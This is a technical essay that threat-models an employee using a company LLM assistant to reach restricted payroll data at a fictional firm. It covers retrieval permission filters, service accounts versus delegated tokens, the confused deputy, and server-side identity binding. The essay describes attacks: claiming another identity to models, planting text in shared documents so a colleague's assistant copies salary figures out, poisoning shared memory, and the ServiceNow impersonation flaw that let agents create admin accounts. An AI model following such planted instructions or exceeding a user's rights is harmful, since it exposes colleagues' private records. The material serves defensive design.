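# Threat modelling the low-privilege employee who uses a company's LLM assistant to reach restricted data

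## How a company assistant reaches company data

A company assistant is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to answer employees' questions from the company's documents, databases and business tools. Microsoft 365 Copilot is one such product, and some companies build their own. A single assistant usually serves the whole staff. A trainee and a payroll manager use the same assistant, and it can reach data that only one of them is allowed to read.

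A threat model describes who might attack a system, what that person can do, and what the defences must protect. The attacker here is a low-privilege user, a genuine, logged-in employee who has rights to only part of the data the assistant can reach and tries to get the rest through the assistant. They don't steal passwords or install malware. Whether the attempt works depends mostly on which program fetches the data and whose rights that program uses.

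### The company and the salary file

Ines works in sales support at Hollin, a fictional maker of industrial pumps, and Ruth runs payroll in its human resources (HR) department. Both use Hollin's assistant, which has a document search, a tool that queries the personnel database, and a shared memory. The shared memory holds short notes that the assistant writes during conversations with any employee and looks up in later ones. Ines wants to read one of the documents, a spreadsheet of everyone's pay called the salary file.

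| Data | Ines (sales support) | Ruth (payroll) | The assistant's own login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook, price lists | yes | yes | yes |
| Sales team's customer folder | yes | no | yes |
| Salary file | no | yes | yes |
| Personnel database: own record | yes | yes | yes |
| Personnel database: other people's records | no | yes | yes |
| Shared memory: notes for all staff | yes | yes | yes |
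| Shared memory: notes from HR conversations | no | yes | yes |

Each person's column shows their entitlement, written E(u), which is the set of records and documents that user u may read. E(Ruth) does not include all of E(Ines), because Ruth may not read the customer folder. The last column has no gaps because the indexing program must open every document to index it. Most of the problems start with that program's full access.

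### Login and session

Suppose Ines asks the assistant how many days of leave she has left and whether she can carry them into next year. Part of the answer is in the staff handbook and the rest is in her personnel record, so answering her uses most of the assistant's components.

Ines must log in before she can ask the assistant anything. Authentication means establishing who someone is, typically with a password and a second proof such as a code on a phone. Microsoft says Copilot uses the same multifactor login that a company has configured for its other Microsoft 365 services. Once the login service accepts Ines's proofs, it issues her a session credential, which her browser sends with every message. The assistant's server verifies the credential and takes her identity from it, not from anything she types.

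Authorization means deciding what an authenticated user may read or do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) treats it separately from authentication because the two fail differently. A system can correctly identify who sent a request and still return a file that person isn't allowed to read.

Companies tend to write their authorization rules in one of two forms. Under role-based access control (RBAC), permissions belong to a role such as "payroll", and administrators assign people to roles. An access control list (ACL) is attached to a document and lists the people and groups who may open it; the ACL on Hollin's salary file lists only the payroll group. The rule that everyone may read their own personnel record fits neither form very well, because it gives each employee access to a different record. Surapani and colleagues list another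 model for such cases, relationship-based access control, which grants access based on relationships such as ownership or membership.

### Searching the documents

The server now passes the question to the document search. Searching a document store and placing the results in the model's input before it answers is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) go through its steps in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Ahead of time, an indexing program cuts the documents into chunks, which should be short enough to have one main point and long enough to make sense alone. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When Ines's question arrives, the search converts it into a vector *q* in the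 same way and compares it with the vector *d* of each chunk. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The search keeps the closest chunks, a further model re-orders them more carefully, and the best few go forward as text.

The formula does not depend on who is asking, so a question about pay will tend to score high against the salary file even if Ines asks it. The indexing program has already read that file under the assistant's own login. The permission filter therefore has to remove from the search results whatever the user may not read.

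Özgür and Uygun (2024) sketched an early version in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*. Their design stores the permitted roles with each document, looks up the user's roles, and searches only the documents where the two match. They report no test of the design but note that most vector databases already support such filters. At Hollin, the search service holds the credential for this step, which belongs to the application. Ines supplies only her identity, which the server copies from her session into the filter. The filter lets through the handbook's passage on leave but would exclude the salary file.

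According to Microsoft, Copilot fetches mail, chats and files through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data. It does this in the signed-in user's context, which is meant to keep it from retrieving anything the user cannot open. This is the vendor's account of the design, not a measurement of how it behaves. The design also relies on the company's existing permissions, even where they are wrong.

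### Tool calls and the credentials behind them

Ines's leave balance is in the personnel database. The assistant gets it through a tool call, which is a request to a program or database whose name and arguments the model writes. The review by Surapani and colleagues describes the cycle as follows. The host, the ordinary software around the model, adds descriptions of the available tools to the model's input. The model writes a structured request, here a leave lookup with Ines's employee number as its argument. The host executes the request and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there.

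The model holds no credentials and opens no connections in this process. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to call a tool is not an authorization decision. The model proposes a call, and another component must decide whether to allow it. This decision arises for many tools. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

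The database checks the host's credential, and Hollin can give the host either of two kinds. A service account is a login that belongs to an application rather than a person, and it often has wide rights. A delegated token lets the assistant act with only one user's rights. Microsoft's developer documentation describes a permission named Files.Read.All, which an application can hold on a user's behalf or in its own right. As a delegated permission, it lets the application read only the files that the signed-in user can open, whereas an application that holds it in its own right can read any file in the organisation. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* describes the second arrangement as "fully unconstrained access" to everything the permission governs.

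Under delegation, the application and the user both need authorization, so the assistant can reach only data that Hollin has granted the application and that Ines may read. If the request passes through several services, the on-behalf-of method that Microsoft documents passes the user's identity and permissions along the chain, and roles stay with the user.

The model might, for whatever reason, put Ruth's employee number into the leave lookup instead of Ines's. If the lookup uses a delegated token, the database rejects it because Ines isn't allowed to read Ruth's record. A service account can read every record, so the database would return Ruth's. The host's own code would then have to check Ines's permissions before querying the database, which it does only if a developer remembered to write that check.

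Delegated tokens don't restrict an assistant to the task at hand because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a permission such as "read files" doesn't specify a task. An assistant that holds Ines's token to answer a question about leave can also read her mail if the token covers mail. This hardly matters for the salary file, since nothing in E(Ines) includes it, but it will matter when somebody else's text steers an assistant that holds Ruth's token.

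### The confused deputy

The service account creates a confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide rights uses them for someone who lacks those rights. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and let it write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and its user's, and had no way to keep them apart.

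Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the case into four conditions. Let Priv(x) be the set of privileges that x has, and let (o, r) be the privilege of performing operation o on resource r. A user U and a deputy D are in a confused-deputy situation when:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
3. U sends a request to D
4. D performs (o, r) as a consequence of that request

In this example, U is Ines, D is the host with its service account, and (o, r) is "read the salary file". The first two conditions hold from the day Hollin installs the assistant, and Ines meets the third every time she asks a question, so only the fourth is left for the defences to prevent. A host that holds only Ines's delegated token fails the second condition, which removes the problem for that request. A host that holds both her token and a service account is less safe than it looks. Gallo proves that the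 confused deputy remains possible if a program may use any credential it holds, regardless of whose request it is serving.

### One stream of text

The host also has to rebuild the model's input each time the model runs, including after every tool call. The input contains Hollin's standing instructions to the assistant (the system prompt), Ines's question, the handbook passage, the database result, and perhaps notes from the shared memory, which the host fetches under the application's login. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p‖d), where the model F receives the task prompt p and the data d joined into one string. The model processes that string as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and produces its output by predicting one token after another.

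Joining everything in this way removes a distinction between instructions and data that older software can enforce. David C compares LLMs with SQL, the usual language for database queries, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can send a database the query and the user's values separately, and the database will then never execute a value as a command. An LLM has no equivalent, although developers do mark off parts of the input with delimiters and labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts these as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

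Whether the problem can be fully fixed is less settled. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible because the model maps instructions and data into the same vector space. The claim applies only to architectures without an enforced separation of control from data, and it leaves open how rare successful attacks could become. David C is more cautious, saying that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

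Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads. David C's example of indirect injection is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the user can be an innocent victim in that case. Ines can inject text directly by typing it to the assistant, or indirectly by writing it into a shared document that Ruth's assistant will later retrieve.

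A successful direct injection would let Ines influence what the model writes, including its tool calls. She would get the salary file only if some component behind the model held a credential that opens the file and used it without checking her rights. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the model has direct access to its tools. If those tools run only on Ines's delegated token, they give her no access she didn't already have.

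### The answer and the log entry

The model's output goes back to the host, which sends it to Ines's browser over the session her login opened, so this step uses no new credential. She learns that she has nine days left and can carry over five of them under the handbook's rules. Anything in the model's input can appear in the answer, so the permission filter has to act before the model runs. The host may also save a note of the conversation to the shared memory, again under the application's login.

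Last, the server writes a log entry using its own credential, and Ines's name is now only a field in the record. The audit record that Microsoft documents for Copilot contains the user, the time, the application, and a reference to each file or message that Copilot accessed, with its sensitivity label. It also shows whether each access succeeded and which policy, if any, blocked it. Separate flags mark a detected attempt to make the model break its rules and a detected prompt injection in a retrieved resource.

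The personnel database may also keep its own log. If the assistant used a delegated token, the log entry can include Ines's name. If it used a service account, the entry shows only that the assistant's login read a record, and an investigator has to match it against the assistant's log to find out who was asking.

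## Describing the attacker: a logged-in employee with limited rights

A threat model for Ines starts with the data Hollin wants to keep from her, such as the salary file and the notes from HR conversations. If D is everything the assistant's own login can read and E(u) is everything user u is entitled to read, the assets to protect from u are D \ E(u), the data in D but not in E(u). These assets differ between employees, and for Ruth they include the sales team's customer folder.

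*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) formally defines entitlement for a hotel-management service whose customers share one database. There, E(u) is a set of hotels, and a user may read any row that belongs to one of them. At Hollin everyone works for the same company, and E(u) has to distinguish single records, since Ines may read her own row of the personnel table but not the next one. The definitions carry over easily enough, but the measurements may not, because they concern separation between hotels, and Baig and colleagues describe their controls within a single hotel as coarse.

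The definitions that follow cover only disclosure, such as Ines reading other people's salaries. They exclude changes to data, though she might also want to change her own salary. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) also counts attacks on integrity, such as those that make an agent delete production data or redirect a payment.

### What Ines can do

The attacker in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is much like Ines. This attacker has logged in under one fixed, low-privilege set of permissions, can query the model without limit, and can adapt each attempt to the previous answers. Zhang and colleagues assume that authentication is secure, which rules out stolen credentials, tampering with the model's parameters or policies, and impersonation in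 the sense of getting past the login as someone else. Ines can still claim in a prompt to be Ruth, and Zhang and colleagues use this kind of role impersonation to test their defence.

Baig and colleagues grant their attacker more. The attacker can:

- put any text into the model's context, by typing it or through documents, emails and database rows that the model reads, and so decide which tools the model calls and with what arguments;
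- send handmade requests to the tool server, with forged or replayed headers;
- log in with a valid credential that has a small entitlement;
- read everything that the tools return to the model.

All of these powers fit an employee. Ines's browser runs on a machine in front of her, so she can alter any request before it is sent, including a header (a field sent with a web request) that names the user. If a server trusted that header, she could pose as another user. An assistant normally shows the user a finished answer and hides the raw tool results, but if we assume she has the last power, Hollin must treat anything that reaches the model as something Ines has seen.

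How much Ines knows about the system matters less. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows the type of model and that it uses retrieval, but has not seen the exact system prompt. It is safer to assume that Ines has seen it, because she uses the assistant every day and models sometimes repeat their instructions. Someone who already controls the model's output gains little from reading those instructions.

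Ines also differs from the attacker in much of the work on prompt injection. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) considers an adversary who controls content, for example in a web page or support ticket, but no code. This adversary wants the agent to make a damaging tool call, such as a refund to the wrong account, and needs no login to attempt it. Ines can also plant content, but she has a login as well.

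### What she cannot do, and other people called insiders

Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot forge a signature made with the private key of the identity provider (the service that verifies who has logged in). They also assume that the attacker cannot obtain the database's credentials, run code on the server or change its source code. Zhang and colleagues exclude credential theft, and that exclusion applies to Ines too.

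These things do happen in companies, but the threat model leaves them out because a company can't stop them at the assistant. If Ines steals Ruth's password and gets past the second login check, the server will treat her as Ruth and correctly return the salary file. The threat model does cover an outsider who persuades Ines to ask questions for him, a case Balashov and colleagues mention, because he gets no further than her rights allow.

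Security specialists would ordinarily call Ines an insider, but much of the LLM literature uses that word for someone else. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, the "insider or operator" has privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores, model versions or deployment settings. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a developer at the company or someone at its cloud provider who can change configuration files or the model itself. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023) assumes that the insider controls the whole application and the user is benign, the reverse of the situation at Hollin. *AgentLeak* (2026) comes a little closer with "malicious insiders with legitimate credentials", but gives them direct access to the system's components and groups them with outsiders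 who have compromised a tool.

The difference affects which controls help. The lifecycle survey lists separation of duties, approval workflows and key management as controls against an operator, but most of these would not help against Ines typing a question. A permission filter does not restrain an administrator who can switch it off. In the survey's scheme, Ines combines three other attackers: the ordinary user who sends prompts, the user who sends many prompts and learns from the responses, and the attacker who controls content that the system may retrieve.

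### The goal, and why the attacker gets the whole model

Scope confinement is the goal that no sequence of requests in a user's session returns data outside that user's entitlement. Baig and colleagues state it for hotels. For single records it becomes

$$\forall u,\ \forall \sigma \in \Sigma(u): \quad \text{Records}(\sigma) \subseteq E(u)$$

where Σ(u) is the set of all sequences of tool calls that could occur in u's session, and Records(σ) is the set of records that the calls in σ return. Document searches and memory lookups count as calls here.

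The condition covers every sequence of calls, including one that an attacker picks call by call, so Baig and colleagues assume the attacker has complete control of the model. The model affects how often harmful sequences occur, but the server determines which records a given sequence returns. Hollin can therefore switch to a model that is cheaper or easier to manipulate without violating the condition. Baig and colleagues see no need to measure how often injections succeed, because the guarantee holds even after an attacker takes over the model. A real server must still be shown to meet the condition, and their argument that theirs does depends on several assumptions about it.

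A defence that relies on the model's behaviour gives a different kind of assurance. Suppose a model wrongly complies with one attempt in a thousand, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

which is about 63% for n = 1,000. With the unlimited queries that Zhang and colleagues allow, any fixed failure rate above zero leads to a breach sooner or later. Their defence works by shifting the model's internal activations while it writes an answer, so they could not have granted total control of the model. An attacker who dictates the output has already beaten a defence of that kind, and what they can report is a success rate for the attacks they tried.

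Granting the attacker total control means the defender can't rely on the model to withhold any secret, even one that looks harmless. Suppose Hollin is happy for Ines to know the average salary in her department. The assistant must not calculate it from the individual salaries, because these would have to enter the model's input. Instead, the database must compute the average and return only that figure, and E(Ines) must include the figure as a separate item.

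Balashov and colleagues set a goal that is looser on this point and stricter on another. They would let the output contain high-level, non-sensitive summaries of private documents. For each secret string s in those documents, they require that

$$\Pr[A(o_{1:T}) = s]$$

be negligible, where A is the attacker and o₁ to o_T are all the outputs the attacker sees over T turns. This covers what someone can work out from the answers as well as what the answers contain. Scope confinement covers only the records returned.

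The probability version is hard to apply to a salary, though. If Hollin has twenty pay grades, Ines has a one-in-twenty chance of guessing Ruth's before she asks the assistant anything, and no defence can make that chance negligible. It would be more useful to measure how much the assistant's answers improve her guess. The formula also applies to the entire secret, whereas Balashov and colleagues count an attack as successful once it substantially reduces the attacker's uncertainty. Scope confinement is a weaker guarantee, but Hollin can check it by comparing the records the assistant fetched with those the person asking was entitled to see.

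### Entitlement, task and intention

When someone complains that an assistant showed or used too much, they may mean that it exceeded what the user is allowed to read, what the task needed, or what the data's owner intended. Scope confinement deals only with what the user is allowed to read.

If an assistant opened the customer folder to answer Ines's question about leave, it would exceed the task but stay within E(Ines), so the formal goal does not forbid this. Baig and colleagues acknowledge the gap. In their 373-trial experiment, they counted a read as a leak if it accessed data from a hotel other than the one the user was working on, even though the user was entitled to both hotels' data.

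Siu and colleagues treat the two limits separately, as data isolation and action alignment. Data isolation requires a permitted path, in a graph of permissions, from the source of information to its recipient. Action alignment requires each action to serve the user's objective. In their example of a failure, a cooking assistant looks up medical records when a user wants recipe suggestions. A server can test data isolation by checking the permissions if it knows where the information came from. Testing action alignment requires judging what a request means. Siu and colleagues represent this judgement by an oracle, an ideal function that real systems can only approximate, for instance with a second LLM.

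In one of their cases, which could come from Hollin, a logged-in user asks for all employee salaries. The user has no right to the HR database, but the agent does. They class this confused deputy as a failure of source authorization, the property that instructions come from authenticated sources. But the user is authenticated, so the request passes that test under their own formula. Data isolation is the test that would catch it, because the salary figures flow to someone who isn't allowed to have them.

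The owner's intention is harder still to enforce. If somebody in payroll saves a copy of the salary file in a folder that all staff can open, the copy is now in E(Ines), and an assistant that shows it to her satisfies scope confinement even though nobody meant her to have it. Baig and colleagues describe a wrong grant by an administrator as producing "a correct system serving a wrong policy", and exclude it from their threat model but still count it as part of the risk. Hollin's only record of what the owner intended is the ACL, so no component can check the ACL against that intention at the time of the request.

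### Where an answer gets its contents

The classes of attack follow from the things that an answer depends on. Write the answer as

$$y = F_\theta(p, q, R, T, M)$$

where p is the system prompt, q the conversation with Ines so far, R the retrieved text, T the tool results, M the notes from shared memory, and θ the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Everyone at Hollin gets the same p, so it should contain nothing that any employee may not read. The lifecycle survey recommends treating system prompts as configuration that users may be able to recover, and not as a place to store secrets. Ines wrote her side of q herself, and the earlier answers in it came from the same sources as the new one.

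This leaves R, T, M and θ. If none of the four holds anything from outside E(Ines), the answer cannot copy a restricted record from them, whatever F does with its inputs. Each one that Hollin has failed to confine to E(Ines) gives a class of attack. The four are worth treating separately because a control on one does little to protect the others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* points out that a defence against memorised training text will not correct a search that returns too much.

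Some of these leaks happen without an attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an HR assistant with unrestricted access to the employee database. Someone asks about company benefits, and the answer happens to include the chief executive's home address or salary details. The paper attributes the disclosure to poorly configured output filters. The assistant would not have retrieved those details if its query had been limited to data the person was entitled to see.

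Shared memory can leak just as quietly. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an assistant stores one user's grocery budget and mentions it to another user in a later session. They add that current benchmarks usually reset the agent's context between tasks, which keeps this kind of leak from showing up. Weights pose a different problem because every employee's question runs through the same θ, so the server has no step at which it could remove the parts that Ines may not see.

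The other four classes come from the terms that define the goal, scope confinement. These terms are a user u, that user's entitlement E(u), the records returned, and one session, and each leaves a gap that an attacker could exploit.

Ines can claim to be someone else in the conversation. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested this on five assistants by claiming to be one of the model's developers. All five rejected the bare claim. They then asked each model to devise a test that would tell a developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that the answers could show knowledge but not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a test, marked the answers and accepted the claim, although the conversation contained no credential or outside evidence.

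When asked afterwards what the new status changed, Qwen and Mistral replied that it gave no extra access. Llama kept refusing requests for hostnames and keys. This is weak evidence that authorization held, because two of the three results are the models' own descriptions of their behaviour and the study observed no tool calls. Abbas and Xu conclude that identity has to come from a security component outside the model. Hollin's server takes u from the session credential, so Ines gains no access by claiming to be Ruth. Such a claim becomes dangerous when a model applies the access rules itself. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle sensitive company data, includes "lying" questions from users who know how the system prompt works and try to exploit it.

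The payroll copy in the all-staff folder is an example of an E(u) that is too wide. Ines can reach it without any trick if the search is good enough to find a file she didn't know existed.

Even when every record returned is inside E(Ines), the records together can reveal something outside it. Balashov and colleagues describe series of innocuous questions, each based on earlier answers, that together reconstruct a secret. Most of their scenarios assume the secret is already in the model's input. Confinement would prevent that, but Ines could still infer restricted facts from permitted ones.

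Ines can also reach restricted data through Ruth's session. She can write text into a shared document and wait for Ruth's assistant to retrieve it. That assistant is allowed to read the salary file because Ruth is, so the formal goal, Records(σ) ⊆ E(Ruth), still holds. If the planted text then causes the assistant to copy figures to a place Ines can open, she gets the data without breaking the goal in either session. Ruth's task did not call for copying anything, and the goal as stated does not track the flow of data between people.

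| Source of the leak | Failed check | Example at Hollin |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | The permission filter passes a chunk from outside E(u) | Ines asks about pay and the answer quotes the salary file |
| Tool results | Nothing compares the record in the tool call with the user's rights | A leave lookup on the service account returns Ruth's record |
| Shared memory | The host fetches notes without checking who may read them | A note from an HR conversation about a pay dispute appears in Ines's answer |
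| Trained weights | Nobody compared the training documents with the rights of the people who would use the model | A model trained on old HR letters repeats a colleague's salary |
| False identity claim | The host or the model takes identity from the conversation | Ines writes that she is covering for Ruth, and the assistant applies payroll's rights |
| Entitlement too wide | None at the time of the request; the permissions differ from what the owner intended | A copy of the salary file sits in a folder open to all staff |
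| Inference from permitted answers | Each check looks at one answer and none looks at the combination | Ines compares a department's total pay before and after one person joined |
| Text planted for a colleague | The model follows a document's text, and nothing limits where the colleague's data may go | Ruth's assistant reads a file that Ines edited and copies pay data into a shared folder |

The derivation covers what reaches Ines as text or as a file. It leaves out side channels, in which someone learns about data from how the system behaves. Moia and colleagues list several for LLM systems, including inference from shared cache hits and from token lengths. An employee could attempt some of these attacks, but the remedies depend on how the provider runs the hardware and the network. Even a perfect record of who may read what would not reveal the attacks.

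An attempt can also involve more than one row of the table. Text that Ines plants might cause Ruth's assistant to save a salary figure as a note in the shared memory, and Ines's assistant could then fetch that note when she asks a related question. Even if the injection in Ruth's session succeeded, Hollin could keep the figure from Ines by letting each employee's assistant fetch only notes that the employee may read.

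## Binding each request to the employee's identity on the server

Scope confinement compares what a session returns with E(u), so the server has to identify u. With server-side identity binding, the server derives the user's identity and rights from a credential it verifies, never from the prompt or the model's output. Threat models for an attacker like Ines usually assume this control works. Most of the engineering is older than language models, but developers still get parts of it wrong.

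### From the login to the filtered query

Suppose Ines asks the assistant what Ruth earns. Her browser sends the question along with the session credential from her login. This credential is typically a signed token, often in a format called JSON Web Token (JWT), which holds a list of claims about the person. Ines's token might contain these:

| Claim | Value in Ines's token | What the server learns from it |
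|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ines's employee number | Who is asking |
| Issuer | Hollin's identity provider | Who vouches for the claims |
| Audience | The assistant's server | Which service may accept the token |
| Expiry | Thirty minutes after issue | When to stop accepting it |
| Groups | All staff, sales support | Which ACLs she matches |

The identity provider signs the claims with a private key that it keeps to itself, and it publishes the matching public key. If m is the text of the claims and s the signature, then

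$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, s) = \text{true}$$

The server can check a signature with the public key but cannot make one. Signing does not hide the claims, so Ines could read her own token and add "payroll" to its groups, but the signature would then no longer match the text and the server would reject the token.

Her request first reaches a gateway, the machine that passes outside traffic to the services behind it. Those services sometimes pass the user's identity to one another in a plain header, which Ines could forge. In the hotel system that Baig and colleagues built, the gateway deletes every identity header that a client sends, so a forged one never reaches an application that would trust it.

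The server then verifies the signature, expiry time and audience, reads the claims, and computes the scope S, the data this request may touch. The hotel system keeps the full list of permitted hotels in the token. That list takes 693 bytes for 200 hotels and 3.9 kB for 1,000, within the system's working limit of 7 kB. A Hollin token couldn't list every document Ines may open, so Hollin's server would use her employee number to find her personnel record and her groups to find the documents whose ACLs give her access. The groups in a token don't change after it is issued, however. If Ruth leaves payroll at noon, a token issued ten minutes earlier still lists payroll until it expires.

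Last, the data layer applies the scope to the query. Let P be whatever condition the model puts in its request, and D all the data the assistant's login can read. The result is

$$\text{Result} = \{\, r \in D : P(r) \,\} \cap S$$

which lies inside S for every possible P. For the salary question, the model might ask the personnel database for Ruth's row. S contains only Ines's row in that table, so the database returns nothing. The document search leaves out the salary file because its ACL lists only payroll. The assistant has no figure to give her, however she phrased the question.

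The database query must preserve the intersection. In SQL, AND binds more tightly than OR, so a filter attached to one half of an OR condition leaves the other half unrestricted. Baig and colleagues put the caller's whole condition in brackets before adding the filter. They tried four conditions designed to widen the scope, and all four returned only the permitted hotel's rows. They also had to handle the user who may read nothing, whose query needs a condition that is always false because a query with no condition would return the entire table.

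### Why threat models assume it

If Ines could choose the identity that the server uses, she could reach

$$\text{Reach}(\text{Ines}) = \bigcup_{v \in U} E(v)$$

where U is the set of all Hollin's employees. That includes the salary file, because Ruth may read it. The permission filter would still compare groups with ACLs correctly, but it would use Ruth's groups. The log would name Ruth. Later checks can't catch the error, because each of them takes u as its starting point.

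Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) divide a system the same way in *Delegation Without Trust*. They trust the identity provider and the components that enforce access, and, like Baig and colleagues, they assume the attacker fully controls the model. Once identity is fixed outside the model, we can ask which attacks Ines can still carry out when she is correctly identified.

The assumption failed in 2025 for a large product, ServiceNow's software, which employees use to order equipment, file support tickets and look things up, partly by talking to an assistant. According to ServiceNow's description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10.

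AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, traces it to two decisions about how outside chat programs connect to the assistant. ServiceNow shipped every customer the same secret for authenticating these programs. The server then linked the conversation to an employee's account by an email address in the request, without asking for a second proof of identity. The secret could at best identify the calling program, so the server never verified who the person was. The catalogue entry confirms the impersonation but doesn't describe these causes.

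According to AppOmni, impersonation alone gave an attacker fairly little, because the replies went to an address the attacker did not control. It became serious because the attacker could also trigger AI agents that acted with the impersonated person's permissions. In Costello's demonstration, an agent created a new administrator account, which he could then log in to. A low-privilege employee could have done the same, and would already have known her colleagues' email addresses. The attack did not require tricking a model into breaking a rule, because the server had identified the requester to the agent as an administrator.

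AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the instances it hosts (The Hacker News, 2026) and gave patches to customers who run their own. The catalogue entry followed in January 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to it that listed no exploitation.

### Carrying Ines's rights to another service

If Hollin's personnel database sits behind its own service, the assistant's server has to show that service which employee it is calling for. Larger deployments have more of these hand-overs. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the relationships involved can span several systems and organisations.

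The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the simplest method, which is to forward Ines's token. Under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, a server must reject any token that was not issued for it and must not pass a client's token on to another service. If Hollin's services all accepted the same token, any service that received it could use it at the others. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, presents the revision as a response to this kind of mix-up and to confused-deputy failures.

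The assistant's server can trade the token in for a new one instead. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out the standard procedure, which at Hollin would run as follows:

1. The assistant's server sends Ines's token to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and names the personnel service as the target. It also proves its own identity.
2. The authorization server validates Ines's token and decides under its policy whether to issue a token for that service.
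3. It issues a new token that only the personnel service should accept. In the standard's worked example the new token lasts one minute.
4. The personnel service verifies the new token and computes the scope from its claims.

The assistant has to identify itself in the first step. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for other tokens.

Under the standard, the new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only Ines, so the personnel service cannot tell the assistant from her. A delegation token names Ines as the subject and the assistant as the actor, the party using her rights. Delegation gives Hollin a better log, because an investigator can see that the assistant made the request on Ines's behalf. The token can also list any programs that handled the request earlier, but a service may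 consider only the subject and the current actor when it decides on access.

In the salary request the subject is Ines under either kind, so the personnel service applies her rights and returns nothing about Ruth. The exchange can still go wrong, because the assistant's server handles tokens for everyone who is logged in and has to submit the right one each time. If it submits Ruth's token while serving Ines, the authorization server can't detect the mistake, which is Gallo's confused deputy again. Cancelling Ines's first token also doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that the server obtained with it, but a one-minute lifetime limits how long they remain usable.

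The standard also lets the authorization server decide whether the new token carries fewer rights than the old one. Dantuluri and Sundi find the same gap in the July 2026 protocol, which ties each token to one server but doesn't require rights to narrow when one agent hands work to another. The protocol also keeps no record of the chain between agents. McGuinness (2026), in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing specifications provide building blocks but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person.

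A stricter rule is possible. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, let an agent pass on a token only if the new token (marked with a prime) satisfies

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

Here a is the permitted action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of hand-overs still allowed. Because d falls at every step, the chain of hand-overs must end. Narrowing permissions this way matters mainly for Ruth, since a helper program that needs one leave balance should not receive her right to read every salary.

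None of this comes with the tools by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, so Hollin can't assume that a server supporting the protocol checks identity. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in control over whose rights a tool call uses. They ran the attack scenarios only on LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two. They work for a company that sells such controls, but they acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to provide authorization. If Hollin builds its assistant on one of them, its own developers will have to add the binding.

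### The argument for confinement and its four assumptions

Baig and colleagues argue in three steps that a server built this way achieves scope confinement for any user u and any sequence of tool calls σ in that user's session, including one that an attacker dictates.

1. No argument in any call sets the scope, so S does not depend on σ.
2. The server computes the scope from the verified token alone, so S = E(u).
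3. Every query carries the filter, and so does every further table that the query draws on. Each returned record therefore lies in S.

It follows that Records(σ) ⊆ E(u), whatever the model does.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Suppose Ines's leave record points to the manager who approved her leave, and a query fetches both records. A filter on the leave table alone would let the manager's record through. Baig and colleagues audited links between tables in the hotel database and found that about two fifths crossed from one hotel to another at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of rows crossed, because hotels shared a registry of returning guests. Every crossing record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

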